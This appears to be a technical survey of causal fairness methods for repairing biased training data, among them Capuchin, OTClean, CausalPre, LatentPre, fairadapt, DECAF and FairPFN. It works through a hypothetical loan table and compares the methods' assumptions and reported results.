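Zheng and colleagues designed CausalPre to work without a graph specified in advance. It extracts the fair relationships directly from the data and uses them to estimate the fair distribution. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018) applies path-specific effects to ranked lists instead of yes-or-no decisions.

Islam and colleagues tested these methods as outsiders, although one of them, Babak Salimi, is also the lead author of the rival method Capuchin. They compared 18 variants of 13 fairness methods on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, using causal graphs from earlier research. Both methods of Zhang and colleagues reduced the total effect of the protected attribute on predictions in all three datasets. Non-causal methods had unpredictable results and often made that effect worse. But the causal methods took much longer to run than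 simpler repairs, and the running time of several appeared to grow exponentially with the number of columns. Results across data repairs generally also varied noticeably with the type of model trained afterwards, so a bank should test a repair with the model it intends to use.

Another problem with the generated records is that they do not describe real applicants, so the bank cannot match them to repayment histories, or add a credit history column if it later finds the old files. They also reproduce only the relationships in the graph, so any real pattern that the graph misses is lost. MData avoids these problems by keeping the original records and changing only some of the labels. It is also faster, taking 0.2 seconds on the Dutch census, compared with 12 minutes for MGraph. For a bank that has the loan table, MData is the more practical choice, provided that the recorded columns include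 everything the officers looked at.

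## Repair by making decisions independent of the protected attribute

The methods of Zhang and colleagues need a causal graph of all the columns, and one missing arrow can cause the audit to miss the discrimination. Capuchin needs only the protected attribute, the label, and a division of the columns into admissible and inadmissible. Salimi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this division is enough to produce training data from which a model will not learn to discriminate.

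### Justifiable fairness

The standard they set for the model is justifiable fairness. Take any set K of attributes that includes all the admissible ones, and fix everyone's values for them by intervention. The model's predictions must then be the same whichever group people belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 2), do(K = k))

This must hold for every such set K and every combination of values k. The condition still allows the protected attribute to influence predictions through admissible attributes, because the intervention blocks those routes when the condition is tested.

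Holding the admissible attributes fixed matters because opposite preferences can cancel out. Salimi and colleagues describe a college where one department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and the other does the reverse. Most men apply to the department that favours women and most women to the one that favours men, so 32% of each sex get in. The discrimination shows up only when one compares men and women who applied to the same department.

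Nobody can check a model's behaviour under every intervention, but there is a condition on the training data that anyone can check:

P(Y | protected, inadmissible, admissible) = P(Y | admissible)

In the repaired data, the label is independent of the protected and inadmissible attributes given the admissible ones. The main result is that any classifier that closely fits such data and reads all the admissible attributes is justifiably fair. In the loan table with a district column, if income is the only admissible attribute, high earners must have the same approval rate in both groups and both districts, and so must low earners. This removes the north–south difference that remains when the bank only deletes the group column.

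The same theorem allows a shortcut, training on the admissible columns alone. Salimi and colleagues object that this reduces accuracy and does not help an organisation that has to release the whole table. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the other columns add no accuracy if the label is independent of them given the admissible ones. A repair can therefore give higher accuracy than dropping those columns only if it leaves some of the dependence in place, which is how Salimi and colleagues explain the higher accuracy in their experiments.

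### What the guarantee assumes

Capuchin doesn't need to be given a causal graph, but it still relies on causal assumptions. The data must come from some causal graph, even if nobody has drawn it, and must show every independence that the graph implies. Salimi and colleagues also assume that the table records all the relevant variables. Like any other repair, Capuchin can add discrimination to the records if the table omits something that the loan officers used, such as credit history.

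A "close fit" means that the model reproduces the rates in the data. Many classifiers instead give each applicant the more likely label. If the pooled approval rates are 72% for high earners and 28% for low earners, such a classifier approves every high earner and no low earner. It treats the groups alike at each income, but the overall gap between their approval rates is 20 points instead of 8.8.

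The guarantee extends to new applicants only if those with a given income are also distributed across groups and districts as they are in the repaired table. Only some of Capuchin's algorithms preserve this distribution.

The condition on the data is sufficient for fairness but not necessary, so Capuchin can "repair" records that were already fair. Salimi and colleagues describe a second college, which admits every qualified applicant and nobody else. Half of each sex is qualified. Qualified women tend to apply to the first department, as do a few men, all of them qualified. The first department admits 80% of the women who apply and 100% of the men, and the second admits 20% and 44%. The college is justifiably fair, since department is admissible and sex has no other influence on admission.

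Now suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the user lists only department as admissible. Capuchin's condition fails because men have higher admission rates within each department. Pooling the rates would admit 83% of applicants to the first department and 36% to the second. Women's overall admission rate would rise to 60% and men's would fall to 40%, although the sexes are equally qualified. Listing qualification as admissible avoids this. The default is dangerous because it treats any column the user forgets to list as inadmissible, even if the column has nothing to do with the protected attribute.

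### An eight-row example

Salimi and colleagues illustrate the repair with a table of eight rows. The columns contain only letters, but the rows could represent loan applications to a bank. Among high earners, the bank approved three of the five applicants from group 2 and both from group 1. The eighth row represents a low earner from group 1 who was refused. This row needs no correction because no other applicant has a low income.

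| | Original rows | Published repair | Deletions only | Insertions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2, high income, approved | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group 2, high income, refused | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Group 1, high income, approved | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group 1, high income, refused | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 1, low income, refused | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows changed | – | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| High earners approved, group 2 / group 1 | 60% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 67% / 67% |

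The published repair deletes two rows and inserts one. It achieves independence but is not minimal, because two changes are enough: either deleting both refusals in group 2, or inserting an approval in group 2 and a refusal in group 1. These minimal repairs imply very different lending policies, since the first approves every high earner and the second approves two-thirds of them.

### Three algorithms

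Capuchin's first algorithm turns the repair into a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem, in which a solver chooses yes-or-no values that satisfy all of the hard rules and as many of the soft rules as possible. Each value determines whether a possible record appears in the repaired table. The hard rules enforce independence. For example, if the table contains an approved applicant from group 2 and a refused applicant from group 1 with the same income, it must also contain a refused applicant from group 2 with that income. The soft rules are to keep existing records and not add new ones, so the solver changes few records.

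These rules depend only on which records exist, so the method numbers identical records to make the counts matter. It numbers Group 2's approved high earners 1 to 120 and its refused high earners 1 to 80. At each income, every remaining combination of group and number must then appear with every remaining decision. If both approvals and refusals remain at some income, they must therefore be equally common, so the repaired approval rate at each income can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

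The smallest repair of the numbered loan table deletes all 140 refusals of high earners and all 140 approvals of low earners. Deleting 100 records from the original table would be enough to make approval independent of group at each income, so the loan table is a counterexample to Salimi and colleagues' statement that the smallest repair of the numbered table is also the smallest repair of the original. The distortion is smaller when each combination of admissible values covers only a few people, or when the solver enforces only some of the rules.

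The second algorithm uses matrix factorisation. It arranges the counts at each income level in a grid with a row for each group and a column for each decision. For high earners, the rows are (240, 60) and (120, 80). The decision is independent of group exactly when one row is a multiple of the other, so that the grid has rank one. The algorithm searches for the rank-one grid closest to the original, measured by squared differences.

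Independent coupling, the third algorithm, replaces each count with its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total, so it needs no search. For approved high earners in group 1, that is 300 × 360 / 500 = 216, or 72% of the 300. The same calculation gives 144 of 200 in group 2. Both groups end up with the pooled approval rates, which are 72% for high earners and 28% for low earners.

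Applied exactly to the loan table, the three algorithms give these results:

| Algorithm | High earners approved | Low earners approved | Gap if the bank applies these rates to similar applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 100% | 0% | 20 points |
| Matrix factorisation | 74.5% | 25.5% | 9.8 points |
| Independent coupling | 72% | 28% | 8.8 points |

Factorisation also changes who is in the table, lowering group 2's share of the high earners from 40% to 36%. Independent coupling keeps that share at 40%. More generally, it preserves the distribution of people across groups and inadmissible attributes, as the guarantee for new applicants requires.

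Finding a minimal repair is hard because adding a record to satisfy one rule can break another. Each possible record is either in or out, so 50 possible records already allow about 10¹⁵ different tables. Salimi and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, which means that every known algorithm that solves all cases can become impractically slow as the table grows. In practice, Capuchin can repair each combination of admissible values separately and use approximate solutions. On 48,000 records from Adult, the algorithms took 12 to 40 seconds.

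### Capuchin's results

To measure discrimination without a causal graph, Salimi and colleagues introduced the ratio of observational discrimination, or ROD. It compares the odds of a favourable prediction for two people with the same admissible attributes, one from each group. With income admissible, the formula is:

ROD = [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, w) × P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 2, w)] / [P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1, w) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, w)]

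A value of 1 means no discrimination, and a higher value means the odds favour group 1. The bank's own decisions give (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 2.67 for high earners and the same figure for low earners. An overall score combines the ratios for all combinations of admissible values, and researchers usually rescale it in published results so that 0 means no discrimination.

An odds ratio can be large even when the gap in percentage points is small. If a bank approved 99% of one group and 97% of the other, the odds ratio would be 3.06, higher than in the loan table, although the gap is only 2 points. A 50% cut in this measure therefore does not mean that the gap in approval rates has halved.

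In the Adult experiment, Salimi and colleagues treated marital status as inadmissible and columns such as occupation, education and working hours as admissible. They repaired only the training data, so accuracy here means agreement with the original test labels. All the algorithms reduced ROD for all three types of classifier. The satisfiability method, with only a small fraction of its rules enabled, cut measured bias by almost half and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

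The remaining bias mostly favoured women, the protected group, and was usually not statistically significant. Salimi and colleagues attribute it to imperfect classifiers and unrepaired test data. Neither cause explains why it mostly favoured women, so a bank using this method should check for overcorrection as well as for discrimination the repair missed.

The second dataset was COMPAS, where the number of prior convictions, the severity of the charge and age were admissible. Factorisation and independent coupling did better on it than the satisfiability method. Salimi and colleagues explain that the satisfiability method's list of rules becomes very long when there are few admissible attributes and many people share the same values. The restriction to rates of 0%, 50% or 100% probably hurts most in the same situation.

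They also compared Capuchin with the disparate impact remover and a 2017 method by Flavio Calmon and colleagues, both of which aim to equalise overall rates. On a simplified version of COMPAS, these two methods brought the races' overall rates closer together but raised ROD, meaning that predictions for people with similar criminal records became more unequal. As in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the two methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed to alter the test data too.

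ROD can also be used to audit a model whose workings are secret, such as COMPAS, the commercial risk score that shares its name with the dataset. For defendants with similar records, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio between white and Black defendants was 0.7 to 0.9 for recorded reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for a high risk score. The scores differed by race considerably more than recorded reoffending did.

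### Choosing what each change costs

Capuchin inserts and deletes whole records and counts every change as equally bad. *OTClean* (Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues, 2024) changes values within records and lets the user set the penalty for each change. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the lowest total penalty, to look for the set of changes that best meets this goal while making the data satisfy the required independence.

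One example in the OTClean paper, recast as loan decisions, has four applicants. In group 1, the bank approved one applicant and refused the other. In group 2, it refused both applicants, whose records are identical. The smallest repair approves one of these two, but no fixed rule can do this, because a rule based only on the records must treat identical records alike. OTClean therefore gives each of the two applicants a 50% chance of approval. With so few people, this might approve both or neither, but in a large table the proportions come out nearly right.

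The costs can determine which correction the bank ends up with. Suppose it makes changes to group and income prohibitively expensive, so that only decisions can change:

- If turning an approval into a refusal costs more than 1.5 times as much as the reverse, the cheapest repair is levelling up.
- If it costs less than two-thirds as much, the cheapest repair is levelling down.
- In between, the cheapest repair is the one that changes only 80 labels.

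Costs of this kind never lead to pooling, except when a ratio falls exactly on a boundary, and then pooling is only one of many repairs tied for the lowest cost. A data engineer who accepts the default cost function therefore makes a decision about lending policy, perhaps without noticing. Unlike Capuchin, OTClean at least lets the engineer state that decision explicitly.

The exact problem is again NP-hard. Pirhadi and colleagues make it manageable by adding a term that rewards spreading each record's probability over several destinations and by allowing small departures from the constraints. An algorithm that repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table can then find an approximate solution much faster. The full transport plan still needs an entry for each pair of an existing record and a possible replacement, and the number of possible records multiplies with every extra column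 in the data.

### Estimating the fair-world distribution directly

CausalPre, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2025, starts from a description of the fair world and skips the search for a cheapest change. It also adds a category that would have helped the second college: attributes unrelated to the protected one, which may influence the label without being on the admissible list. The target distribution is:

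P(all columns except the label) × P(label | admissible and unrelated columns)

The first factor preserves the relationships among the other columns, so women in the manual-labour example keep their real distribution of strength. The second redraws the label from the permitted columns only. If there are no unrelated columns, the result is the distribution that independent coupling produces, and for the loan table it again gives the pooled rates. CausalPre therefore suits a bank that would choose pooling, but not one that would choose levelling up.

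CausalPre's advance is in how it estimates the distribution. Twenty columns with ten values each allow 10²⁰ combinations, too many to count, so CausalPre groups strongly related columns into small overlapping clusters and links the clusters through the columns they share. With six columns, it might estimate the whole distribution as P(V₁, V₂) × P(V₃, V₄ | V₁) × P(V₅, V₆ | V₄). Choosing the best clusters is also NP-hard, so CausalPre uses a rule of thumb. It puts the label in its own cluster with the permitted columns most closely related to it.

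Zheng and colleagues describe the last step as modifying records, but their algorithm draws new values for every column. The output rows therefore do not correspond to real applicants, a drawback shared by the data that Zhang and colleagues generate.

Zheng and colleagues tested CausalPre on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, the sister dataset of Adult. Their version of Census-KDD has 196,130 records and 28 columns. They measured utility as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On Census-KDD, the repair reduced ROD by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network. Utility fell by less than 0.7%, and the repair took under two minutes. They think the more powerful models did worse on fairness because they pick up finer correlations, including spurious ones.

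Some of the remaining 23% to 41% may be noise. Their version of ROD gives every combination of admissible values the same weight, however few people it covers, and then takes the absolute value of a logarithm. Chance differences in combinations with few people can therefore push the score above zero even for a fair model. Taking the absolute value also hides which group the remaining bias favours.

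A variant called CausalPre+ blends the fair distribution with the original one, for users who would accept some discrimination in return for accuracy. It worked reasonably well on COMPAS, but on Adult and Census-KDD, even a blend made up of 99% the fair distribution could leave noticeable discrimination.

### When the older methods failed

Zheng and colleagues call a repair invalid if the resulting model discriminates more than one trained on the original data, or predicts worse than one trained without the protected and inadmissible columns. This is a sensible minimum, because deleting those columns is simpler than repairing the data. Capuchin's factorisation and satisfiability methods often produced invalid repairs, which they attribute to strict independence constraints that remove too much information. The satisfiability method also failed to finish on Census-KDD within eight hours on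 32 parallel threads.

OTClean performed about as well as CausalPre on COMPAS, the smallest dataset, but exhausted the machine's 256 gigabytes of memory on Adult and Census-KDD. On artificial data with 60 million records, CausalPre handled 70 columns, while Capuchin's factorisation method ran out of memory at 20.

*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (March 2026) found Capuchin's satisfiability method invalid in every test that finished. In an artificial dataset where the true causes were known, the method failed to block all the unfair paths, which the paper attributes to heavy distortion of the data.

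These findings conflict with those of Salimi and colleagues, who found that models trained on their repaired data predicted much better than models trained without the dropped columns. The results probably differ partly because Salimi and colleagues tuned the satisfiability method to enforce independence only approximately. The newer experiments also used altered versions of the older methods. Capuchin has no category for unrelated attributes, so Zheng and colleagues repaired the other columns with the original code and then redrew the unrelated ones. They ran OTClean both in its original form, which also adjusts the test data, and in a version that repairs only the training data. These adaptations are reasonable, but the same three researchers wrote both of the newer papers and had their own methods to promote. The memory failures are strong evidence about scale, but the verdicts of invalidity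 are weaker evidence about how Capuchin performs when its own designers tune it.

### Inferring an attribute that nobody recorded

All these methods depend on dividing columns cleanly into admissible and inadmissible, but some columns are hard to classify. The March 2026 paper gives the example of a zip code in a loan application. It correlates with race, but it may also show that an applicant lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. Treating the zip code as inadmissible discards that warning. In another example, a university wants to predict academic success and treats test scores as inadmissible because wealthier students can pay for preparation and repeated attempts. But a poor student's high score may be a sign of resilience, which no column records.

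The paper's method, LatentPre, tries to recover the useful part of such columns in four steps:

1. It cuts the arrows from the protected and inadmissible attributes to the label.
2. It adds a hidden attribute that influences both the label and the inadmissible columns most directly related to it. By design, the hidden attribute is independent of the protected one.
3. It splits those inadmissible columns into two sets and removes the direct links between them. The two sets and the label then act as three separate indicators of the hidden attribute, which is usually enough to estimate it.
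4. It guesses each person's hidden category, re-estimates all the probabilities from those guesses, and repeats until the results settle. It then generates new data and deletes the hidden attribute.

The experiments simulated ambiguous columns by moving randomly chosen useful columns to the inadmissible list, one each in Adult and COMPAS and six in Census-KDD. They simulated missing columns by deleting the same numbers of columns.

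| Dataset | Ambiguous columns: cut in ROD | Utility lost | Missing columns: cut in ROD | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

The hidden attribute clearly helps prediction. On the Adult dataset with an ambiguous column, utility rose by almost 15% as the number of hidden categories increased from one, which is the same as having no hidden attribute. The paper does not credit the hidden attribute with the gains in fairness, which come from cutting the arrows. The method is slower than CausalPre and took 43 minutes in the hardest case.

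It is much less clear what the hidden attribute measures. The data can determine it only up to a relabelling of its categories, so the method can sort students into, say, six types, but it can't show which type is resilient or whether resilience separates them at all. Motivation, a good school or a lenient examiner could produce the same pattern. None of the experiments includes a measure of resilience. To justify the name, someone would have to compare the inferred categories with an independent assessment of the same students.

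The hidden attribute's independence from the protected one does not show that it is legitimate either. The paper tests this independence on all three datasets and finds almost no association with sex or race, but LatentPre imposes the independence from the start, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The requirement excludes legitimate traits that differ between the groups, such as credit history, but allows illegitimate influences that are unrelated to the protected attribute. If the bank's officers disliked applicants from certain streets regardless of group, the hidden attribute could encode that prejudice, and the repair could then treat it as useful information.

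The fairness guarantee also has a gap. The paper argues that the hidden attribute cannot introduce unfairness because it is independent of the protected one. But a model trained on the repaired data uses test scores, not the hidden attribute itself. The scores still carry information about the hidden attribute, so success still depends on them after the repair. This dependence violates the condition in Salimi and colleagues' theorem, which also assumes that no relevant variable is hidden.

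Suppose there are equal numbers of rich and poor students, half of each group is resilient, and only resilient students succeed. Among the rich, 90% of resilient students and 70% of the others get high scores. Among the poor, the figures are 50% and 10%. A model that uses only scores will give high scorers a 64% chance of success and low scorers 33%. Its average predicted chance of success is 58% for rich students and 42% for poor ones, although the true rate is 50% in both groups. If the model also uses family background, its average for each group is correct, but it gives a rich student with a high score a 56% chance and a poor student with the same score 83%. In both cases, the protected attribute influences the prediction by a route that the user had ruled out.

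The large cuts in ROD suggest that this problem was limited in the three datasets. COMPAS improved least, and the paper acknowledges that powerful classifiers may still exploit correlations there. A bank could reasonably try LatentPre when an ambiguous column matters a lot for accuracy, provided it audits the finished model. It should not tell an applicant that she lacks resilience, or any other quality, based on a category the software inferred. If the bank believes such a quality should count, it is better to find a direct measure and then decide openly whether that measure is admissible.

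## Repair by adjusting people's attributes or estimating unbiased labels

Repairs that make decisions independent of group usually leave people's incomes unchanged. A bank that regards income as inadmissible may instead want records of what group 2's members would have earned, and what the bank would have decided, if they had belonged to group 1. Estimating those values requires assumptions that the audit did not establish. Another approach keeps people's attributes and uses the biased decisions to estimate the ones that unbiased officers would have made. It also requires assumptions that the audit did not establish.

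### Giving each person the same rank in the other group

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, present a method for adjusting attributes and a free software package, fairadapt, that implements it. The user supplies a causal graph, picks one group as the baseline, and lists the admissible attributes, which keep their recorded values. The method then goes through the other columns that group membership affects, adjusting causes before their effects. In each column, it gives every person outside the baseline group the value that someone of the same rank has in the baseline group.

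Suppose an applicant in group 2 earns $30,000, which is more than 70% of her group earns. If the 70th percentile of income in group 1 is $41,000, that becomes her adjusted income. Savings come next because they depend on income. She has saved $5,000, which is more than 40% of the people in group 2 who earn $30,000 have saved. Her adjusted savings are the 40th percentile of savings among people in group 1 who earn $41,000, say $9,000. Few people have exactly the same income, so the software estimates these percentiles with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

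If a column has only two values, many people tie for the same rank, and the method breaks ties at random. In the loan table, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 have high incomes. All 200 high earners in group 2 keep their incomes, and each of the group's 300 low earners becomes a high earner with probability 1/3.

The method then treats the bank's decision as one more column. The bank refused 80% of group 2's low earners, so a refused low earner ranks somewhere in the bottom 80%. In group 1, the bank refused only the bottom 60% of low earners and the bottom 20% of high earners. If her adjusted income is still low, she therefore has a 25% chance of an approval, and if it is now high, a 75% chance. On average, this gives:

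| Group 2 applicants | Approvals before | Approvals after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 high earners | 120 | 160 | 80% |
| 100 low earners whose income becomes high | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 200 other low earners | 40 | 80 | 40% |
| All 500 | 180 | 320 | 64% |

If income is admissible, the same procedure amounts to levelling up, or to levelling down if group 2 is the baseline. Plečko and Meinshausen concede that the choice of baseline is somewhat arbitrary. They describe a variant that averages each applicant's predicted chances under both baselines. For the loan table, this gives 70% for high earners and 30% for low earners.

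They also sketch a way to treat an attribute as partly admissible. For example, Black defendants may have more prior convictions partly because the police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. The user can set the method to remove the effect of race that comes through policing and keep the rest.

### When rank is not preserved

The method assumes that someone who earns more than 70% of group 2 would also have earned more than 70% of group 1 had they belonged to that group. No data can test this, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Plečko and Meinshausen defend the assumption partly as the smallest change that makes the two distributions match. They also find it hard to see how it could be fair for very successful people to lose their rank.

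Discrimination can scramble ranks, though. If employers kept everyone in group 2 out of senior jobs, the most able people in the group may earn little more than their colleagues, and the group's ranking by income could depend mostly on luck.

Plečko and Meinshausen prove a weaker guarantee that holds even if the rank assumption is wrong. With no admissible attributes, a model's predictions for the adjusted data still have the same distribution in both groups. In the loan table, group 2 would still get about 320 approvals, but some would go to the wrong people. The method is therefore better suited to training a model than to telling an applicant what would have happened to her. In the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the baseline, the software reduced one man's number of prior offences from 17 to 13 and another's from 20 to 11. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest such figures could help explain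 a prediction to the person concerned, but acknowledge that this depends on the rank assumption.

Even the weaker guarantee requires a correct graph with no hidden common causes, in which nothing influences the protected attribute. The Adult dataset did not fit the graph earlier researchers had used, because the women in it were younger than the men and more likely to be Black. Plečko and Meinshausen attributed this to the sampling. They dropped everyone who was not white and then discarded men until the ages matched, which left 26,052 of 48,842 people. This may be acceptable in an experiment, but a bank could not reasonably delete its non-white applicants before repairing its data.

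Over 20 random splits of that reduced dataset, no rival method beat fairadapt on both accuracy and the gap between the groups' rates. On COMPAS, reweighing, an older, much simpler method that changes how much each record counts in training, did slightly better.

To use the resulting model, the bank has to adjust each new applicant's figures according to her group before scoring her, as with the disparate impact remover. It also has to adjust the labels along with the other columns. Plečko and Meinshausen give an example of adjusting the other columns but not the labels. An admissible attribute that has no influence on the outcome then starts to predict it, because the attribute reveals the group and the old labels still contain the group's effect.

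### Generating records with chosen arrows removed

Another way to produce adjusted records is to train a generator on the real data and then alter the generator. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one part learns to produce artificial records and another learns to tell them from real ones. The generator has a small network for each column, which reads only that column's direct causes in the graph. To remove the arrow from group to approval, the user gives the approval network a substitute value for group but leaves the artificial applicant's own group entry unchanged.

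The repaired approval rates depend on which group is substituted. If the generator had learned the loan table perfectly, drawing the substitute group at random would give approval rates of 70% for high earners and 30% for low earners. Always using group 1 would raise the other group's approval rates to those of group 1 at each income level. Van Breugel and colleagues compared the two options on a credit dataset after changing some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals. Both options removed the direct effect, but the random draw matched the original data less well because it sometimes treated applicants as members of the disadvantaged group.

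To equalise overall approval rates, the user also has to cut the arrow from income to approval. With random substitutes, everyone in the loan table would then have a 50% chance of approval whatever their income, and a model would have nothing to learn. Fairadapt equalises overall rates by changing incomes, so approval still depends on income in its repaired data.

The Adult results show the same drawback, but it is milder. The AUC figures are for models trained on the artificial records and tested on real ones.

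| Arrows into income removed | Direct effect of sex on predictions | Overall gap between the sexes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| From sex only | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| From sex and inadmissible columns | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| From sex and every column it affects | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.672 |

Removing one arrow closed most of the overall gap, which is odd because Zhang and colleagues used the same graph and traced most of the gap to marital status. Part of the difference may arise because they audited the data, while these figures describe a model's predictions.

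Some of the apparent loss of accuracy on Adult comes from scoring the models against the original labels. Van Breugel and colleagues added the refusals to the credit dataset themselves, so they could score models against the earlier labels. Against those labels, removing the direct arrow raised the AUC for the disadvantaged group from 0.71 to 0.88, while deleting the protected column before training other generators gave 0.83 at best.

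Van Breugel and colleagues also tested the generator with incorrect graphs by randomly removing, adding and reversing arrows in the credit graph. The generator still eliminated the direct effect, but missing arrows made the artificial data less realistic. The test was lenient because they avoided adding arrows that would create new indirect routes from ethnicity to approval. In another test, they hid the education column and got similar results. Since they had planted the discrimination themselves, neither test covers a case like the unrecorded credit history, where a hidden cause produces the whole gap and there is no discrimination to remove.

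Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied the same three kinds of cut to nine generators in 2,520 runs on Adult and COMPAS. Cutting arrows reduced the gap between groups in every family of generators, including ones that add noise to protect individuals' privacy.

Golob and colleagues describe their new diffusion generator, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records, as producing the fairest data they tested, but the loss of accuracy makes this less impressive. On Adult, keeping only the admissible routes reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.159 to 0.039 but lowered the AUC from 0.805 to 0.622. Cutting every route reduced the gap to 0.025, but the AUC fell to 0.493, which is no better than guessing, and a model that cannot tell high earners from low earners will naturally treat the sexes alike.

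Generators that build data from counts of pairs of columns lost less accuracy than the others. The AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.737 when the admissible routes remained, but these generators kept a gap of 0.125. Golob and colleagues explain that they leave out the forbidden pairs before training. The other generators query a trained network on combinations of values it has never seen.

On COMPAS, adjusting a finished model's predictions left a much smaller gap than cutting arrows in one of the count-based generators (0.023 against 0.148). Golob and colleagues reply that anyone training a model on published data can skip that adjustment, whereas a repair made inside the generator is already in the data. This is a good argument for a statistical agency, but it matters less to a bank that trains its own model.

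### A model trained on simulated discrimination

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to do without a user-supplied graph. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, adapted to tables. For each training example, a program creates a random causal model with a two-valued protected attribute and generates records from it. It then sets the protected attribute's influence to zero and generates the outcomes again. The transformer learns to predict these fair outcomes from the biased records. After training on about 1.5 million of these causal models, it can make predictions for a new table, with the protected column marked, without further training.

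FairPFN is designed to remove the total effect of the protected attribute, and the user cannot declare any attribute admissible. For the loan table, the goal would be to remove all 28 points. FairPFN produces predictions and does not change the records. Robertson and colleagues say it could also generate fair versions of the other columns, but they did not test this.

Robertson and colleagues compared the method with others on 600 artificial datasets. In 40% of them, no other method was both fairer and more accurate, although some were given the true causal quantities. On a dataset of law students and on the Adult dataset, the remaining average effect of race was below one percentage point, and accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. Measuring this effect required assuming a causal graph for each dataset, so the estimates depend on how accurate those graphs are.

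FairPFN relies on a new dataset resembling its simulations. When Robertson and colleagues gave it a protected attribute that other variables influenced, or several protected attributes at once, it behaved like an ordinary classifier. In the law school data, it reduced the influence of race but made predictions correlate more strongly with sex. Its results varied most on datasets with fewer than 250 records, and it sometimes overcorrected where the original effect was large. In each case, a user would get predictions with no sign that the correction had failed, so the bank would still need a separate audit.

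Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested TabPFN, the general-purpose model that inspired FairPFN. TabPFN is also trained on causal simulations, but without the fair outcomes. It was usually more accurate than simpler models, but its fairness was inconsistent. In one test on Adult, they removed 70% of a subgroup of women with long working hours from the sample that TabPFN learned from. The gap in its predictions was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for a complete sample of the same size. For logistic regression, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.13. Liu and colleagues suggest that causal training cannot make up for people who are missing from the data. They did not test FairPFN in this way, but nothing in its design restores missing people either.

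### Working back from corrupted labels

If the attributes are sound and only the decisions are biased, the bank can try to model the bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* assumes that each group has a best rule for predicting the deserved decision. The two rules approve the same share of their groups and make random errors at the same rate. Bias then removes some of the disadvantaged group's records, at a rate that depends on the deserved decision, and turns each remaining deserved approval into a recorded refusal with probability ν.

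Suppose another bank has 500 applicants in each group, and half of each group has strong applications. Unbiased officers would approve 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones. No records are missing, but the bank recorded half of group 2's deserved approvals as refusals, so ν = 0.5.

| Applicants | Deserved approvals | Recorded approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong | 200 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
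| Group 1, weak | 50 of 250 | 50 of 250 |
| Group 2, strong | 200 of 250 | 100 of 250 |
| Group 2, weak | 50 of 250 | 25 of 250 |

If the bank knows ν, it can divide group 2's recorded approval rates by 1 − ν. The 40% rate for strong applicants becomes 80%, and the 10% rate for weak ones becomes 20%. The bank can also estimate how likely each refusal is to be wrong. Of the 150 strong applicants it refused, 100 deserved approval, so the chance is two in three for strong applicants. The chance is one in nine for weak ones.

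Usually nobody knows ν. A model that gives each applicant the most common recorded decision for her group and type of application would refuse everyone in group 2. *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that this can be prevented by a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the model to approve the same share of each group among people with recorded approvals. The best rule, approving strong applicants and refusing weak ones, meets this constraint even on the biased records. Among people with recorded approvals, it approves 200 of 250 in group 1 and 100 of 125 in group 2, or 80% of each. It disagrees with 275 of the recorded decisions. Refusing everyone also meets the constraint but disagrees with 375, so the best rule is the model that meets the constraint and matches the records most accurately.

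The theorem has conditions on how noisy the labels are and how large group 1 is. If group 2 in this example were more than three times as large as group 1, refusing everyone would mismatch fewer records, and the method would fail.

The equalized odds constraint would exclude the best rule in this example, because it also requires equal approval rates among people with recorded refusals. The best rule approves 20% of those people in group 1 and 40% in group 2, since many of group 2's refusals are wrong. Requiring equal overall approval rates works here but can fail when records are missing, because the best rule may then approve different shares of the two groups in the file.

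All of this assumes that both groups deserve approval equally often. The same records could come from an unbiased bank if group 2's strong applicants deserved approval only 40% of the time. The equal-opportunity model would then approve all of them, even though unbiased officers would refuse most. An auditor who finds unequal approval rates can't determine from them whether the bank is biased.

The original loan table violates the assumptions even if group 1's approval rates are the right benchmark for everyone. High earners are more common in group 1, so a rule that approves high earners approves different shares of the two groups. No single ν fits both income levels. Approving only high earners covers 75% of group 1's recorded approvals and 67% of group 2's, which fails the equal-opportunity test. Estimating a separate ν for each income level would be safer than assuming one. Reviewers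 could do this by deciding a sample of old applications without seeing applicants' groups.

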